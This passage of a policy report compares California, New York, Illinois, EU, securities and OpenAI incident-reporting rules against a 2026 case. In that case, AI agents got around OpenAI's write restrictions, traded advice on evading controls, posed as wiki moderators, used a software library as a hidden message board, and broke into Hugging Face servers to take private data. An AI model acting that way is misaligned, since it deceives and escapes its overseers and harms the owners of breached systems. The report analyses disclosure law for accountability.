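Three of California's four kinds of incident clearly do not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the volunteers' lost time was worth far less than $1 billion. The fourth is deception of the developer. The agents did get around OpenAI's restriction on writing to websites, and they exchanged advice on avoiding other restrictions. But they used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which would have done little to hide them from OpenAI, and those that posed as moderators were deceiving the wiki's users rather than OpenAI. The state would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated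 a material increase in catastrophic risk. Someone could argue that thousands of agents cooperating to escape restrictions demonstrated this, but OpenAI would make the first judgment, and it could reasonably have decided that no report was due.

New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force. If they had been, the deadline would have been about June 25, but their definitions would probably have led to the same answer.

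Under the European code, the agents had not clearly committed a cybersecurity breach, since anyone can edit the wiki, and they had done no serious harm to property. Constantin concludes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI still sent the Commission a report at some point, so it may have read the rules more broadly or decided to be helpful.

The securities rule did not apply because OpenAI wasn't publicly traded, and there is no sign that the agents exposed anyone's personal data.

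OpenAI's framework would have covered the wiki case, but OpenAI didn't publish the framework until September. If staff had been using it and had sorted the case on June 22, OpenAI would have made the case public by June 30 on the six-day track, or by about July 9 on the twelve-day track, two days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But the wiki belonged to a third party, so staff might well have put the case on the track with no deadline.

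| Rule | In force in June 2026? | Report due? | To whom | Deadline, if a report was due | Would the public have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | July 7 | At most in an anonymous yearly summary |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Probably not | Department of Financial Services | About June 25 | Probably not |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Probably not | Emergency agency and attorney general | About June 25 | At most in an anonymous yearly summary |
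| EU code of practice | Yes | Probably not | AI Office and national authorities | June 27 or July 7 | No |
| US securities rule | Yes | No | Investors | Four business days after finding it material | Yes |
| State data breach laws | Yes | No | People whose data leaked | Varies by state | Not necessarily |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Yes | The public | June 30, July 9 or no fixed date | Yes |

California law might not have required OpenAI to report the more serious break-in at Hugging Face either. The agents carried out a cyberattack, but they didn't injure anyone or do anything close to $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk. Europe's rules fit this case better because the agents breached another company's servers and took private data.

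### Misbehavior that does no measurable harm

Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behavior it finds in testing, unless the behavior involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under a rule specific to its industry. California's rule on deception is a partial exception. It might apply to the model that told itself to ignore its developer, but only if OpenAI thought the behavior showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

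The chemical law has no such gap, at least on paper, because companies must report evidence of a risk before it causes an injury. If section 8(e) had been written like most of SB 53, a company with Maltoni's results could have waited for its workers to die. (The chemical law didn't exist in 1973, so the vinyl chloride makers had no such duty.)

Harmless incidents can be useful warnings. The agents that used OpenAI's software library as a message board in May did little damage, but other agents were using the same board shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The United crew's narrow escape was also harmless, but people were harmed when another crew later made the same mistake.

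But it is hard to write a rule for reporting misbehavior that caused no harm. Toxicologists have long experience of deciding when tumors in rats should worry people, but nobody has comparable experience with AI agents. An agent that ignores an instruction to use only local files might be an early sign of something dangerous or just a badly designed product. Chemical companies had decades of test results to guide them and still left thousands of reports unfiled, so a "substantial risk" standard would probably give AI developers even more room to decide that nothing needed reporting.

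A simpler rule could depend on what the agent did. For instance, it could require developers to report every case in which an agent entered, wrote to or changed someone else's computer system without permission. That would cover the Hugging Face case and probably the Medicare portal. It might cover the wiki, though lawyers could argue over whether letting anyone edit a site counts as permission. It would not cover the message board inside OpenAI's library, so lawmakers would need a separate rule for agents that evade their developer's controls.

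### Who should hear, how soon, and who can check

Industry groups have mostly pushed for narrower rules. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and California's chamber of commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported the bill. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, thinks AI should meet the same standards as other high-risk scientific research. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

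Broad rules can overwhelm regulators with reports, as critics often warn and as the 11,000 that EPA received in the 1990s show, especially when companies have an incentive to send everything. But NASA handles far more reports every year because it has staff to read them and pick out the urgent ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, treats how to sort incident reports as one of California's important early choices, and says the state will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the study's writers has since joined the office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which is on the reporting side.

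A regulator with the right staff could therefore handle more reports than these laws are likely to produce. As things stand, California's first summary may have almost nothing in it.

Another objection is that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for problems, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. In California, Illinois and the EU, the reporting period begins when the developer discovers a problem or has reason to believe there is one, so a developer can avoid missing the deadline by not reading its logs. OpenAI found some of its June cases only in August or September. A duty to monitor would have brought those cases to light sooner, but a shorter reporting deadline would not have.

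Leniency could also help. EPA's capped penalties and NASA's promise to pilots both gave people a reason to come forward. The AI laws keep reports confidential, which may ease a company's fear of bad publicity, but neither SB 53 nor the May version of Illinois's bill reduces the penalty for a developer that reports a problem late. The aviation model wouldn't fit AI developers perfectly, because it protects individual pilots from losing their licenses, while a developer mostly fears losing customers or delaying a release. It might work better for engineers who caused or missed a problem and worry about their jobs.

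A confidential report to the government doesn't warn the people affected. If a developer's agent breaks into a computer, neither SB 53's reporting section nor Illinois's May amendment requires the developer to tell the owner. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal, and even an on-time report to an office in Sacramento would not have alerted the agency to check its systems. Researchers and other developers would miss the warning too, as TWA's pilots did when United warned only its own pilots. To reduce the risk of helping attackers, a developer can tell the victim privately first and publish the details once the flaw is fixed.

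Under nearly all of these rules, it matters when a developer learned of an incident, and the developer usually supplies that date. Outsiders need the logs to check it, but California dropped its audits, Illinois's don't begin until 2028, and METR's reviews depend on the companies' permission. State prosecutors can sometimes force developers to hand over logs, but only for incidents the prosecutors have already heard about. Constantin reports that 15 states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, and that California's attorney general is reportedly investigating.
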